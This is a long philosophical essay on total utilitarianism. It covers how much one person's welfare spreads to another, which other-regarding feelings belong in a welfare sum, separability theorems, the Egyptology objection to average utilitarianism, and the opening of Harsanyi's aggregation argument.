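*Is shared misery double misery?* (2014) is the study that comes closest to measuring the model's fraction. It used 51,380 yearly observations from an Australian household survey that recorded nine kinds of event, including illnesses and financial shocks. On average, an event that happened to someone's partner affected that person's mental health about 15% as much as the same kind of event happening to them directly. In the model, this ratio equals the fraction because the back-and-forth between the partners enlarges both effects by the same proportion. The figure may overstate sympathy, since one partner's financial loss is usually the other's as well.

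*The Transmission of Mental Health within Households*, published in 2021, used the same Australian survey and compared people with themselves in other years. Living with a partner in poor mental health was associated with a substantial drop in life satisfaction, larger than the drop from being unemployed oneself. But a depressed partner may also need care or stop earning, so the drop may not come from low mood spreading between partners.

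Stavrova and Chopik (2023), in *Don't Drag Me Down*, asked which partner changes when couples become more alike. They followed 21,894 German and Dutch couples, some of the German ones for 37 years. In Germany, the happier partner's satisfaction started 1.8 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 and then fell by about 0.06 points a year, while the unhappier partner's stayed flat. Stavrova and Chopik see this as a sign that bad moods have more influence than good ones. Some of the pattern could arise without the partners influencing each other, because people who give an unusually high or low answer tend to give a more ordinary one later. If satisfaction also declines a little in most long relationships, both trends would lower the happier partner's answers, but they would cancel out for the unhappier partner.

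Studies of teenagers disagree about whether unhappiness spreads. *Spreading of healthy mood in adolescent social networks* (Hill, Griffiths and House, 2015) found that healthy mood spreads among friends but depression doesn't. Having enough friends in a healthy mood could halve the chance of developing depression over 6 to 12 months, or double the chance of recovering from it. *Spreading of components of mood in adolescent social networks* (Eyre, House and colleagues, 2017) looked at components of mood such as tiredness and sleep, and found that teenagers whose friends had worse mood were more likely to get worse themselves. Both studies adjust statistically for friends' similarity, so Shalizi and Thomas's objection applies to them. If Hill and colleagues are right that friends in a healthy mood make a difference only when there are enough of them, a fixed fraction per friend is also the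 wrong model.

### What this implies for the fraction

If we count being happy as 1 and not being happy as 0, then in Framingham a next-door neighbour's becoming happy raises a person's expected happiness by about 0.2. The figure is about 0.15 for a nearby friend and 0.05 for a spouse. These figures are probably too high, even if similarity and shared surroundings contribute nothing to them, because Fowler and Christakis related two people's happiness at around the same time, and influence runs both ways. If Ann and Bob each pass on 0.1 of their welfare to the other, and their private fortunes vary independently, a simple comparison of their happiness gives about 0.2.

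A fraction of 0.2 can't be typical of all ties either. Each Framingham participant had about ten recorded ties to family, friends and coworkers, so the fractions would sum to about 2. The model's results stop making sense once that sum reaches around 1.

I would guess that the fraction is around 0.15 or a little lower for couples, and below 0.1 for most friends and neighbours. For neighbours it could be zero, and the roommate studies give little reason to think that happiness spreads between people who happen to live side by side. The sad-neighbour case assumed a much larger fraction, a third, since Ann's welfare fell by 6 and Bob's by 2. At 0.15, Bob's welfare would fall from 10 to 9.1, and at 0.05 it would fall to 9.7.

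If bad moods spread more easily than good ones, a single fraction can't describe both. Suppose Ann and Bob pass on to each other 0.15 of their losses and 0.05 of their gains. Cutting Ann's private welfare by 6 then lowers the total by about 7.1, while raising it by 6 adds only about 6.3. Preventing a misfortune would therefore add more to the sum than providing an equally large private benefit, even though the sum gives no special weight to the worse off.

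### What a happiness score leaves out

These estimates all concern how people answer questions or what they write. In Framingham, a person could move from happy to unhappy by answering one question slightly less cheerfully than before, or by falling into despair. Both changes count equally in the fraction of 0.2.

People also use scales differently. If Bob avoids extreme answers, his reactions to Ann will look small next to hers. The 15% figure for couples largely avoids this problem because it compares two effects on the same person's scale. Another problem is that after rich people move in, Bob may call his life a 6 instead of a 7 because his standard for a 7 has risen, even though his life hasn't changed. Luttmer argued that this didn't explain his result, but it's a risk whenever we compare answers across places.

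In the Framingham study, a friend who became happy raised a person's chance of being happy by 45% (95% confidence interval 4% to 122%) if the friend had been examined within the past half year. The effect was no longer significant when the gap was much over a year. If Ann is sad for ten years and Bob gets used to it within one, the fraction of her lifetime welfare that reaches him is much smaller than the fraction measured in the first few months.

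Happiness scales also have no agreed zero. A 4 out of 7 may describe a life well worth living or one barely worth living, and more interviews would not settle where zero falls. We therefore can't use surveys like these to determine whether the 2,000 people in the large-population case are above zero.

Welfare may also include things that nobody feels. If it consists in satisfied desires, and Bob wants Ann's treatment to work, his life goes worse when it fails, even if nobody tells him. A survey of his mood won't detect that loss.

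## Which feelings about others belong in the sum

People have many attitudes to one another's lives, such as Bob's hope that Ann's treatment will work. A total utilitarian has to decide which of these attitudes to include in the sum. If too many are included, some people may be counted several times.

Suppose that Ann and Carl are equally ill, and a doctor has one dose of a medicine that is worth 10 units of welfare to whichever of them gets it. Ann has five friends, each of whom wants her to have the dose enough to give up 2 units of their own welfare for it. Carl has no friends. If the doctor adds up everyone's preferences, treating Ann scores 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 and treating Carl scores 10, so Ann gets the dose because she has friends. She would get it even if the dose were worth 15 to Carl.

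Although the medicine does no more for Ann than for Carl, her score is higher because her recovery is counted six times, once for her and once for each friend who wants it. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori 2026) cites the economist Paul Milgrom, who argued in 1993 against including such concern for others in welfare analysis. If one person cares about another's consumption, including that concern counts the consumption twice.

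### Minding and concerning

Ann's friends might reply that they would be miserable without her, and that their misery would be as real as her illness. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, distinguishes two effects your situation can have on me. A *minding effect* is a change in my happiness, as when I feel bad because you are suffering. A *concerning effect* is a change in what I want, beyond any change in how I feel. Ng, who equates welfare with happiness, would count minding effects but not concerning effects. The sum of welfare already includes the person the concern is for.

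In his example, a man wants only his own welfare to be high, while a woman gives full weight to her own welfare and half weight to his.

| Outcome | His welfare | Her welfare | Sum of welfare | Sum of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 13 | 17 |

She would choose z over x even though her own welfare is 2 lower in z, so her concern for him is real. But she prefers x to y, while the sum of preferences is higher for y because it counts his welfare 1.5 times and hers only once. Ng thinks x is clearly better than y, and his argument doesn't depend on the plain sum. An egalitarian who treats the two people alike would also choose x, because their welfare levels are 7 and 2 in x and 6 and 2 in y.

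Economists sometimes told Ng that pure concern for others can't exist, because anyone who chooses to help must be happier for having helped. He answered with a story in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. Button B gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a very pleasant life. You will forget this world as soon as you press, so you can't feel guilty or proud later. Ng expects most people to press B, although A would make them happier. The story makes it hard to deny that people can want something for others even when getting it would make them less happy, but it doesn't help much in working out how much of an ordinary friendship consists of such wants.

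If Ann's recovery would make each friend 2 units happier, total welfare is 20 against 10, and Ng would agree that treating her is better. He imagines a lottery to decide which of two people dies, one with no close friends and the other with many relatives who love her. Most people, he says, would hope that the woman with the relatives survives, because her death would cause more suffering. That is a judgement about which outcome is better, and it doesn't imply that we may skip the lottery. A doctor could draw lots between Ann and Carl out of fairness and still hope that Ann wins.

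If the friends would feel no different either way, treating Ann and treating Carl each add 10 to the sum of welfare. Real friends are somewhere in between, probably nearer to this end. At a fraction of 0.05, which is plausible for friends, each friend gains about 0.5 from Ann's recovery, and the other 1.5 of their preference is concern for her. Treating Ann then adds 12.5, which is more than treating Carl adds if the dose is worth 10 to him, but less if it is worth 15. The doctor can't find out how much the friends would gain by asking how strongly they want Ann to recover, because their answers will mix that gain with their concern.

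### The friend who never hears

Bob's fall from 10 to 8 in the sad-neighbour case is a minding effect, so it counts. If he instead lived abroad, wished Ann well and never heard of her misfortune, Ng would leave him at 10, for a total of 14.

The economist and utilitarian John Harsanyi gives a reason to disagree in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He held that a person's welfare depends on their *informed preferences*, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. He argued that we want our friends to actually be happy and don't want to live in a fool's paradise. On this view, Bob's life has gone worse without his knowing it. Harsanyi also objected that people who equate welfare with happiness can't allow for truly altruistic acts. This objection doesn't apply to Ng, who accepts that people sometimes act against their own happiness and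 claims only that happiness is what makes a life go well.

If Bob's life does go worse, counting his loss as well as Ann's isn't double counting, because two lives have gone worse. But then all five of Ann's friends lose 2 if she goes untreated, whatever they feel, and Carl is in the same position as in the doctor's first calculation. Whether that calculation was a mistake therefore depends on what welfare is. Someone who equates welfare with satisfied desires can avoid the result by counting only each person's desires about their own life, though it is hard to say whether a father's hopes for his daughter are about his own life.

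### External preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude more than Ng did. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, sets out Dworkin's argument, which starts from a law school that admits only white students. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a *personal preference*. He may also favour it because he despises black people, which is an *external preference*, meaning a preference about what other people should get. Dworkin classed friendly preferences about others as external too. He made the same complaint as Carl, that if utilitarians count these preferences, a person's chances will depend partly "on the respect or affection [other members of the community] have for him".

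Dworkin called this double counting. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that ignoring some of a person's preferences is undercounting, and so fails to treat that person as an equal. Hart's reply works well against someone who adds up preferences but excludes some, but it is much weaker against Ng, who adds up everyone's welfare.

Dworkin later based his argument on the content of external preferences. He held that a utilitarian who gives everyone equal weight can't stay neutral about a Nazi's preference that Jews should have less, because that preference contradicts equal weight. Chang points out that this argument would also exclude preferences that come from any rival moral theory, however egalitarian, and that it doesn't apply to ordinary affection, which isn't a theory. Ann's friends like her without believing that Carl matters less.

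It is still odd to count people's moral opinions as part of their welfare. In the unequal-pair case, (2, 19) has a higher total than (10, 10), by 21 to 20. Add two onlookers who each prefer equality with a strength of 1, and the sum of preferences favours (10, 10) by 22 to 21. The economists Fehr and Charness, whom *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes, want something like this, because they think it makes little sense to compute the best policy as if people cared only about their own consumption when many dislike inequality. They have a good point about onlookers whom inequality distresses, because distress lowers welfare. But an onlooker who merely believes that equality is better has offered an argument against the plain sum, and we should judge that argument on its merits, not by how many people believe it.

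Mori gives a formal argument for leaving concern for others out of the sum. In his model, each person's preferences are the sum of a part about their own outcome and a part about everyone else's. He requires *individual sovereignty*, meaning that if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does. A society that meets this requirement and is rational about risk must rank options by a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts alone, and concern for others can affect only the weights.

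The weights can bring Carl's problem back. In one method that Mori examines, society's weight for Ann relative to Carl is the geometric mean of the relative weights that individuals give them. Suppose that each friend cares twice as much about Ann getting the dose as about Carl getting it, and that Ann favours herself exactly as strongly as Carl favours himself. Ann's and Carl's own weights cancel out, so society's relative weight is 2^(5/7), or about 1.64, and Ann gets the dose. Mori himself warns that someone with many friends or a large family could weigh more than someone without them. Equal weights would also satisfy sovereignty and would leave Ann and Carl tied, but they would need a separate argument.

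Mori's requirement also means giving up the Pareto principle applied to people's full preferences. He reports that Eden and Piacquadio (2026) keep that principle and find that people's concerns about others then determine the social ranking almost entirely. The Ann and Carl case suggests why. If a million strangers each had a preference of strength 0.001 about who gets the dose, they could add 1,000 to one side, and the patients' own stakes of 10 would hardly matter.

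### Excluding malice and keeping sympathy

Many people would like to count friendly feelings and ignore hostile ones. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum but kept people's extra concern for family and friends. He argued that utilitarian obligations rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. He thought a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, except for the malicious part of his personality.

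Goodwill towards everyone is a doubtful reason for counting sympathy that extends only to some people. Suppose Ann has no friends and Carl has five enemies, each of whom wants the dose to go to Ann with a strength of 2. Harsanyi would ignore the enemies and score both patients at 10. If Ann has five friends instead, he would score her at 20 and Carl at 10. Carl therefore does worse when Ann has friends than when he has enemies, though an impartial well-wisher has no more reason to favour Ann in one case than in the other. Harsanyi admitted in a footnote that utilitarians still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. As Chang records, he later followed Dworkin and excluded all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

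That position is consistent, but Ng thinks it excludes too much. A mother's sorrow at her child's death may be worse for her than starvation, and she suffers it no matter how we classify the preference behind it.

| Attitude | Ng | Harsanyi, at first | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob grieves for Ann | Counts | Counts | Ignored, as Ng reads him |
| Bob wishes Ann well but never hears of her loss | Ignored | Counts | Ignored |
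| A sadist enjoys someone's pain | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Someone wishes Carl ill but feels nothing | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

Ng's principle is the easiest to state, since it asks only whether someone's happiness changes. Its cost is in the third row.

### Sadists, resentful neighbours and mourners

Chang retells a comparison by the economist Amartya Sen. In one outcome, a government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each person ends up with the same welfare either way, so a total utilitarian has to rank the outcomes as equally good.

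Utilitarians usually reply that such cases don't happen. R. M. Hare argued that no real sadist or Nazi has desires intense enough to outweigh the suffering of the victims. Chang answers that the desires needn't be intense if enough people have them. If torture lowers the victim's welfare by 100 and raises each spectator's by 0.01, the total rises once there are more than 10,000 spectators. Discounting sadistic pleasure by 99% only raises the threshold to a million.

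Sadism is only part of what is disturbing here. Suppose a new railway line saved 10,001 commuters a little time, worth 0.01 to each, and left one worker in equally terrible pain. The totals would be the same, with no malice to exclude. Someone who objects to both cases objects to letting many tiny gains outweigh one person's agony, and leaving sadistic feelings out of the sum won't answer that objection.

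Testing whether sadistic pleasure is worthless in itself requires a case without a victim. Suppose a sadist enjoys a film because he believes the suffering in it is real, although the actors are unhurt and well paid. He is better off and nobody is worse off. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, held that no pleasure is bad in itself and that sadism repels us because sadists always do harm. People who think the film makes things no better must reject the Pareto principle, at least when welfare includes pleasures like this one.

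Resentment raises the same problem in reverse. If we ignore the resentment of the detested man's six neighbours, his good dinners no longer lower the total, which seems right. But suppose he plants a hedge, and the neighbours feel better because they no longer see him eat. The hedge is good for six people and bad for no one, yet if we ignore resentment, we can't count it as an improvement.

It seems better to count the neighbours' pain and be careful how we respond to it. If officials cut people's dinners whenever the neighbours complained, they would reward resentment, and there would soon be more of it. Ng accepts that we may have to disregard some real feelings in practice because of such side effects. Hare offers a similar defence, and Chang objects that the wrongness of persecuting a minority shouldn't depend on whether the majority's prejudice would fade. A total utilitarian who counts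 all happiness can't fully meet that objection.

Grief is different because the grieving person may not want to be rid of it. Suppose a pill would return Bob from 8 to 10 while Ann stays at 4. On Ng's view the total rises from 12 to 14, provided the pill has no other effects. Bob might refuse it, even after careful thought, because he doesn't want to feel cheerful while Ann is miserable. Harsanyi would then say the pill makes Bob's life worse. Harsanyi cites Sigmund Freud, who reportedly refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly.

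Ng denies that satisfying a preference has any value in itself. He describes a woman so curious about a box that she would open it even knowing that it holds a deeply distressing photograph, and he thinks a colleague who takes it away does her a favour. But the woman would probably be grateful later, whereas Bob might never be. Total utilitarians can accept either answer about the pill, since the dispute is over how much welfare to assign Bob. Whether fitting grief has a value beyond anyone's welfare is a question about the function that aggregates welfare.

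### When everyone is a utilitarian

Utilitarians care about other people's welfare, and some of those people are utilitarians too. If Ann's welfare comes from Bob's and Bob's comes from Ann's, it may seem that neither has any definite welfare to add up.

In the extreme case, each person's welfare equals the other's, so both could be at 10 or both at -5, and nothing determines which. If each instead gets half of the other's welfare and has no other source of welfare, the only solution is zero for both. A sensible solution requires, roughly, that the fractions of others' welfare reaching each person sum to less than 1, and it is above zero only if somebody has some private welfare. Full impartiality breaks the first condition, because everyone would gain everyone else's welfare in full.

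Ng's distinction removes most of the puzzle. A utilitarian wants total welfare to be high, but she need not be any happier when it is. If she isn't, her wish is a concerning effect. If she leaves such wishes out when she adds up welfare, the circularity does not arise. Any pleasure she takes in other people's happiness is an ordinary minding effect, and in real people that pleasure is a small fraction of the happiness that causes it.

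The puzzle is harder for someone who adds up preferences. Let W be the sum of everyone's other preferences, and suppose that one utilitarian wants the grand total T to be high, with strength k. Then

T = W + kT

and so T = W / (1 - k). If k is 1, there is no solution unless W happens to be zero. If k is 0.5, her wish doubles the total. With several utilitarians, the strengths of their wishes have to sum to less than 1. But for a fixed group of utilitarians, the total for every outcome grows by the same factor, so their wishes don't change which outcome comes first. Ann's friends do change it, because they want the medicine for her and don't care whether Carl gets it. If they cared equally about both patients, the scores would be 20 and 20.

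## Separability: when other people can be ignored

Once we have decided which feelings count towards people's welfare, each person has a welfare number in every outcome, and we still have to choose the function that combines these numbers. Much of the case for adding them rests on separability, the principle that when we compare two outcomes, we can ignore anyone whose welfare is the same in both.

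Tarsney and Thomas define it for groups of any size. Let X and Y be two groups of people with their welfare levels, and let Z be a *background population*, meaning people or animals whose welfare is the same whichever option we choose. Write X + Z for the two groups taken together. A ranking is separable if, for every X, Y and Z,

X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y.

Every additive function passes this test, because V(X + Z) = V(X) + V(Z) and V(Y + Z) = V(Y) + V(Z), so V(Z) cancels when the two are compared. In the unequal-pair case, the total is 21 for (2, 19) and 20 for (10, 10). Adding a third person at 3 to both options makes the totals 24 and 23, and adding a million people at 3 still leaves a gap of 1.

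### Why sad neighbours are no counterexample

How bad Ann's misfortune is depends on whether Bob lives next door. Critics of addition often infer that the value of one life depends on others, so we can't treat lives separately, but this doesn't follow.

Ann and Bob both start with a well-being of 10, or (10, 10). If Bob lives elsewhere, Ann's misfortune leads to (4, 10). Bob is equally well off either way, so we can ignore him and compare Ann at 10 with Ann at 4. If he lives next door and her misfortune saddens him, it leads to (4, 8). Bob has lost 2, so separability no longer justifies ignoring him. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) call people who are equally well off in both options "unconcerned individuals". Their condition is that the levels of those people make no difference to the ranking.

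To find a real violation of separability, the critic needs someone like Dora, who lives abroad and is at 6 whatever happens to Ann. Suppose we can help either Ann or Carl, and neither choice affects Dora. Separability fails if helping Ann is better when Dora is at 6 but helping Carl is better when Dora is at 2. Sympathy can't produce such a case, because it works by changing people's welfare, and separability only lets us ignore people whose welfare is the same whichever choice we make.

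Someone may still insist that Bob at 8 because of sympathy is better or worse than Bob at 8 because of a toothache. This critic has to reject *Pareto indifference*, the assumption that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given Pareto indifference and two other technical assumptions, the ranking can depend only on welfare levels. The critic therefore rejects an assumption made before welfare is summed, and needs a function with a term for relationships.

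### From separability to a sum

Separability doesn't mention adding, or even numbers, but together with a few further conditions it implies the sum. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) lists these conditions as anonymity, completeness, Pareto and continuity. It credits the result to Blackorby and Donaldson, starting with a 1984 paper, and to a 2022 chapter on separability by Thomas. The version Blackorby and colleagues prove has a fifth condition, about critical levels.

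| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who has which level, so (4, 10) is as good as (10, 4) |
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good |
| Pareto | An outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one is better |
| Continuity | If one outcome is better than another of the same size, a small enough change in anyone's welfare leaves it better |
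| A critical level | For at least one population, there is a level at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse |

Anyone who accepts all five, along with separability, must rank outcomes by

V = [f(w1) - f(c)] + [f(w2) - f(c)] + ... + [f(wn) - f(c)]

where f rises with welfare and c is the critical level. The total utilitarian's choice is f(w) = w and c = 0.

We can see where the sum comes from by taking someone who judges, about pairs of people, that (1, 1) is as good as (4, 0) and that (4, 1) is as good as (9, 0). By the first judgement, raising one person from 1 to 4 exactly makes up for lowering another from 1 to 0, so the step from 1 to 4 is worth the same as the step from 0 to 1. By the second, the step from 4 to 9 is also worth the same as the step from 0 to 1. If we can add these worths like numbers, the step from 4 to 9 must also make up for a fall from 4 to 1,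 which would make (4, 4) as good as (9, 1). Neither judgement covers that comparison, but we can derive it by adding a third person.

Suppose three people are at (4, 4, 0). If we ignore the first person, the other two are at (4, 0), which is as good as (1, 1), so (4, 4, 0) is as good as (4, 1, 1). If we then ignore the second person, the other two are at (4, 1), which is as good as (9, 0), so (4, 1, 1) is as good as (9, 1, 0). Therefore (4, 4, 0) is as good as (9, 1, 0). The third person is at 0 in both, so we can ignore them too, and (4, 4) is as good as (9, 1).

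Each step is therefore worth one unit, whoever takes it, so we can set f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, f(4) = 2 and f(9) = 3. For this person, f is the square root. Smaller steps give the values in between, and continuity ensures there are no gaps. Blackorby and colleagues prove the general result with a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman about overlapping groups that can each be ranked on their own. With only two people there would be no overlap. Separability for a fixed pair adds nothing to Pareto, because if one person is equally well off in both options, the better option is the one that is better for the other.

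Separability also helps us compare populations of different sizes. Suppose that adding one person at level 1 to the population of Iceland would make things neither better nor worse. By separability, this is still true if the population of Peru also exists, so Iceland and Peru together are as good as Iceland, Peru and the extra person. Since Iceland is the same on both sides, we can ignore it, and Peru is as good as Peru with the extra person. The critical level for one population is therefore the critical level for all of them. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) relies on the same step.

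We can then make any two populations the same size by adding people at the critical level to the smaller one. In the large-population case with f(w) = w and a critical level of 1, we add 1,990 people at 1 to the ten people at 10, which doesn't change that population's value. Both populations now have 2,000 members, with totals of 2,090 and 200. The difference is 1,890, the same as the difference between their critical-level utilitarian scores of 90 and -1,800.

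The result fails without the condition that some critical level exists. Suppose someone always ranks the larger population higher, however miserable its members, and uses total welfare only to compare populations of equal size. This ranking is separable and meets the other four conditions, but adding a person is never neutral, whatever their welfare, and no sum of f(w) can reproduce the ranking.

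### A separable rule that isn't a sum

Separability does not guarantee a sum without continuity. *Leximin* compares the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the next worst-off if they are tied, and so on. It is separable, because removing someone who is equally well off in both outcomes does not change the lowest level at which the outcomes differ. But it is not continuous, and no f can represent it as a sum of real numbers.

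To see why, suppose there were such an f. The step from 2 to 3 is an improvement, so it raises f by some positive amount, say 0.01. Leximin ranks (0.001, 2) above (0, 3) because the worst-off person is slightly better off, so the step from 0 to 0.001 must raise f by more than 0.01. The same holds for every other step of 0.001 up to 1, so f must rise by more than 10 between 0 and 1. If we divide the same interval into a million steps, f must rise by more than 10,000. We can divide it as finely as we like, so no finite value of f(1) is large enough.

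Leximin fails continuity for the same reason. (1, 1) is better than (1, 0.5), but (1 - a, 1 - a) is worse than (1, 1 - a/2) for every positive a. If a person at 1 gains a thousand units and a person at 0 loses a millionth of a unit, leximin ranks the result as worse.

That is, (0, 1,001) is better than (0, 1), but (-0.000001, 1,001) is worse than (0, 1). Any loss to the worst-off person, however small, reverses the ranking.

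*A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* describes a milder version of the same idea that some philosophers use. This version represents the value of a life by a list of numbers instead of a single number, and some entries take priority over others. Such views can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and still be separable.

### Which sum?

The conditions leave f open, so both the plain sum and a prioritarian's sum of square roots satisfy them. Blackorby and colleagues see an advantage for the plain sum when the welfare scale has no fixed zero. Suppose we add 100 to everyone's number in the unequal-pair case, so that the options become (110, 110) and (102, 119). The plain total is still higher for the unequal pair by 1. The square-root total was higher for the equal pair before, by about 6.3 to 5.8, but is now higher for the unequal pair, by about 21.01 to 20.98. If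 the zero is arbitrary, the square root gives no definite answer. For a fixed population, the plain sum is the only separable function that meets the other conditions and always gives the same ranking after such changes of zero and unit.

But this argument gives a total utilitarian only limited support. As Bader observed, the plain sum also needs a real zero when populations differ in size, and with a real zero the prioritarian's function works too. Blackorby and colleagues report that when population size can vary, no ranking that meets their conditions is both separable and independent of where zero lies, because a fixed critical level is itself a fixed point on the scale. They propose fixing the scale by assigning 0 to a neutral life and 1 to an excellent one.

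### Egyptology

So far we have assumed separability. The usual argument for it is an objection to average utilitarianism. Suppose that 100 people lived in the past and that a couple today could have a child at welfare 5. If the past people averaged 8, the child lowers the average to about 7.97. If they averaged 2, the child raises it to about 2.03. For an average utilitarian, whether the child's life makes the world better therefore depends on how well past people lived, so a discovery in Egyptology could change the answer, which most people find absurd.

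McMahan, who raised the problem in a 1981 review essay, explains why it is awkward for the average utilitarian to leave out the dead. If we average only over the people alive after a choice, then killing someone with below-average welfare raises the average. Parfit's solution was to average over everyone who ever lives, so that a victim still counts, with a life that is now worse. But that average includes the ancient Egyptians, whom Parfit brought into the argument in 1984.

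McMahan's own example has 10,000 living people at welfare 1, and a choice between adding 100,000 people at 5 or 1,000 people at 50. Average welfare would be 4.64 or 5.45, so by that measure it is better to add the smaller, happier group. If we then learn that 1 million people in the recent past were also at 1, including them makes the averages 1.36 and 1.05. The larger group is now the better addition, even though nothing about the people we can affect has changed.

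An average utilitarian might reply, correctly, that every theory about consequences requires facts we don't have. But a total utilitarian doesn't need to know about the past million people, because they add the same amount to both totals.

The objection also applies only when a choice changes how many people there are. When the number of people is fixed, average and total utilitarians rank outcomes identically, and Blackorby and colleagues confirm that the average is separable for such comparisons.

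### Strangers and neighbours

Tarsney and colleagues doubt that the Egyptology objection supports full separability, which lets us ignore everybody who is unaffected. They consider a view that counts inequality as bad only between people in a morally significant relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. On such a view, it could be wrong to create a child with a slightly good life who would be much worse off than everyone around them. The others' welfare matters to that verdict even if the child's arrival doesn't affect them, so the view isn't separable. Yet it isn't absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists is. The welfare of strangers strikes us as irrelevant, but we can accept that without agreeing that the welfare of a child's own community is irrelevant too.

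Blackorby and colleagues prove a result that seems to close this gap. Their premise is only that we can ignore people who are already dead and whose lives were the same in both options. For any fixed set of at least three people, this premise and the Pareto principle together imply separability for the living as well.

The proof changes when people live. Dora is alive now and has a lifetime welfare of 6 in both options. We can imagine versions of the two options in which she has the same welfare but lived long ago and died before anyone else was born. Everyone's lifetime welfare is unchanged, so by Pareto indifference each new version is exactly as good as the original. We can ignore Dora when comparing the new versions because she is long dead, so we can also ignore her when comparing the originals.

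Someone who cares about relationships will object to moving Dora. If she was the poorest member of a rich community, sending her to the distant past ends the inequality between her and her neighbours, even though everyone's welfare stays the same. On this person's view the two versions aren't equally good, so they have to deny Pareto indifference. That may be easy if they think unequal relations are bad in themselves, but hard if they think such relations are bad because they make people's lives go worse. In the second case the welfare levels already include the harm, so they have no reason left to resist full separability.

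### Averages within each generation

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, looks for a way to keep the average without the Egyptians. He finds it plausible that the number of future people doesn't matter much in itself, provided there are enough of them for rich and varied lives and the population continues. What matters is that people at each time live well. He therefore takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, such as a year, and adds up the averages:

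V = a1 + a2 + ... + an

where a1 is the average for period 1, and so on. A child born this year now raises or lowers only this year's average, and the ancient Egyptians drop out.

Grill has a good reason for assigning each life to the period in which it begins. Suppose we instead counted people in every year they were alive, and that two people are born together. One lives to 80 with lifetime welfare of 90. The other could live to 80 with welfare of 50, or die at 70 with welfare of 48. The early death is worse for the person who dies and doesn't benefit the other. But it removes a low score from the last ten yearly averages, so the sum of those averages rises by 130.

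Grill admits that his view doesn't answer a broader worry behind the Egyptology objection, because it still implies that a life can add less value the happier the person's brother is, if they are born in the same period. He finds that hard to accept for people who already exist, but easier for future people. If we set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people will be born that year, he is willing to say that the benefit is worth half as much as we thought.

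Tarsney and colleagues reply that sharing a birth year is no more significant than sharing a planet with the pharaohs. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child had contemporaries in Egypt she could never reach or hear of, and their prosperity could make her child's happy life count as a loss. If animals count, a couple today might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when billions of cicadas hatch, because the child would raise the average of a smaller cohort by more. Special relativity also implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two births in galaxies far apart came first, so the ranking of two outcomes could depend on the speed of the person ranking them.

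Their most damaging example involves only three people. In outcome B, one person is born one period later than in outcome A, and everyone is worse off by 1.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Born in period 1 | 21 and 31 | 30 |
| Born in period 2 | 11 | 10 and 20 |
| Period averages | 26 and 11 | 30 and 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |
| Total welfare | 63 | 60 |
| Average of all three | 21 | 20 |

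The person at 21 lowers the average of period 1. In B, that person is born in period 2 instead and, even with one unit less, raises the average there. Both averages rise while all three lives get worse, so Grill's sum goes from 37 to 45. Total and average utilitarians agree that B is worse. The example loses little of its force if we doubt that the same person could have been born a period later, because the other two are still worse off in B, and the person born later has a worse life than the person they replace.

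This is a stronger objection than the Egyptology one. Some people can accept that a life's value depends on its contemporaries, but it is very hard to call an outcome better when it is worse for everyone in it. The objection also matters outside philosophy, because economists who model climate policy often add up each period's average welfare, usually for convenience.

Choosing the groups differently would not help. Putting everybody in one group gives the ordinary average, and putting each person in their own group gives the plain sum. With any grouping in between, if a choice can move people between groups, a move like this one can raise two averages at once. We also can't group people by the relationships that matter morally so that only connected lives affect each other. Tarsney and colleagues point out that such relationships don't sort people into separate groups. You are connected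 to your grandparents, and they were connected to theirs, and the chain may run back to ancient Egypt without your having any significant relationship to the people there.

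## Harsanyi's argument for adding, and the replies to it

In 1955, Harsanyi gave an argument for adding that starts from risk instead of separability. Most choices are between *prospects*, which give each possible outcome a probability. A treatment, for example, may work or fail. Harsanyi argued that anyone who ranks prospects rationally, and never overrules people when they all agree, has to rank them by adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took adding for granted.

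### The premises

Harsanyi assumes that what is better or worse for each person follows *expected utility theory*. The theory assigns each outcome a number for Ann, her utility, and one prospect is better for her than another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher. The theory rests on four axioms. Completeness and transitivity require a consistent ranking of all prospects. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which is better. Continuity requires that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third is better than the second, and another is worse.

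We can build Ann's utility scale from gambles, with a neutral life at 0 and a very good life at 10. If a middling life is exactly as good for her as a gamble with a 40% chance of the very good life and a 60% chance of the neutral one, its utility is 4.

Harsanyi also assumes that the overall ranking of prospects, from better to worse all things considered, follows expected utility theory. So each outcome has a social value V, and the value of a prospect is the average V of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

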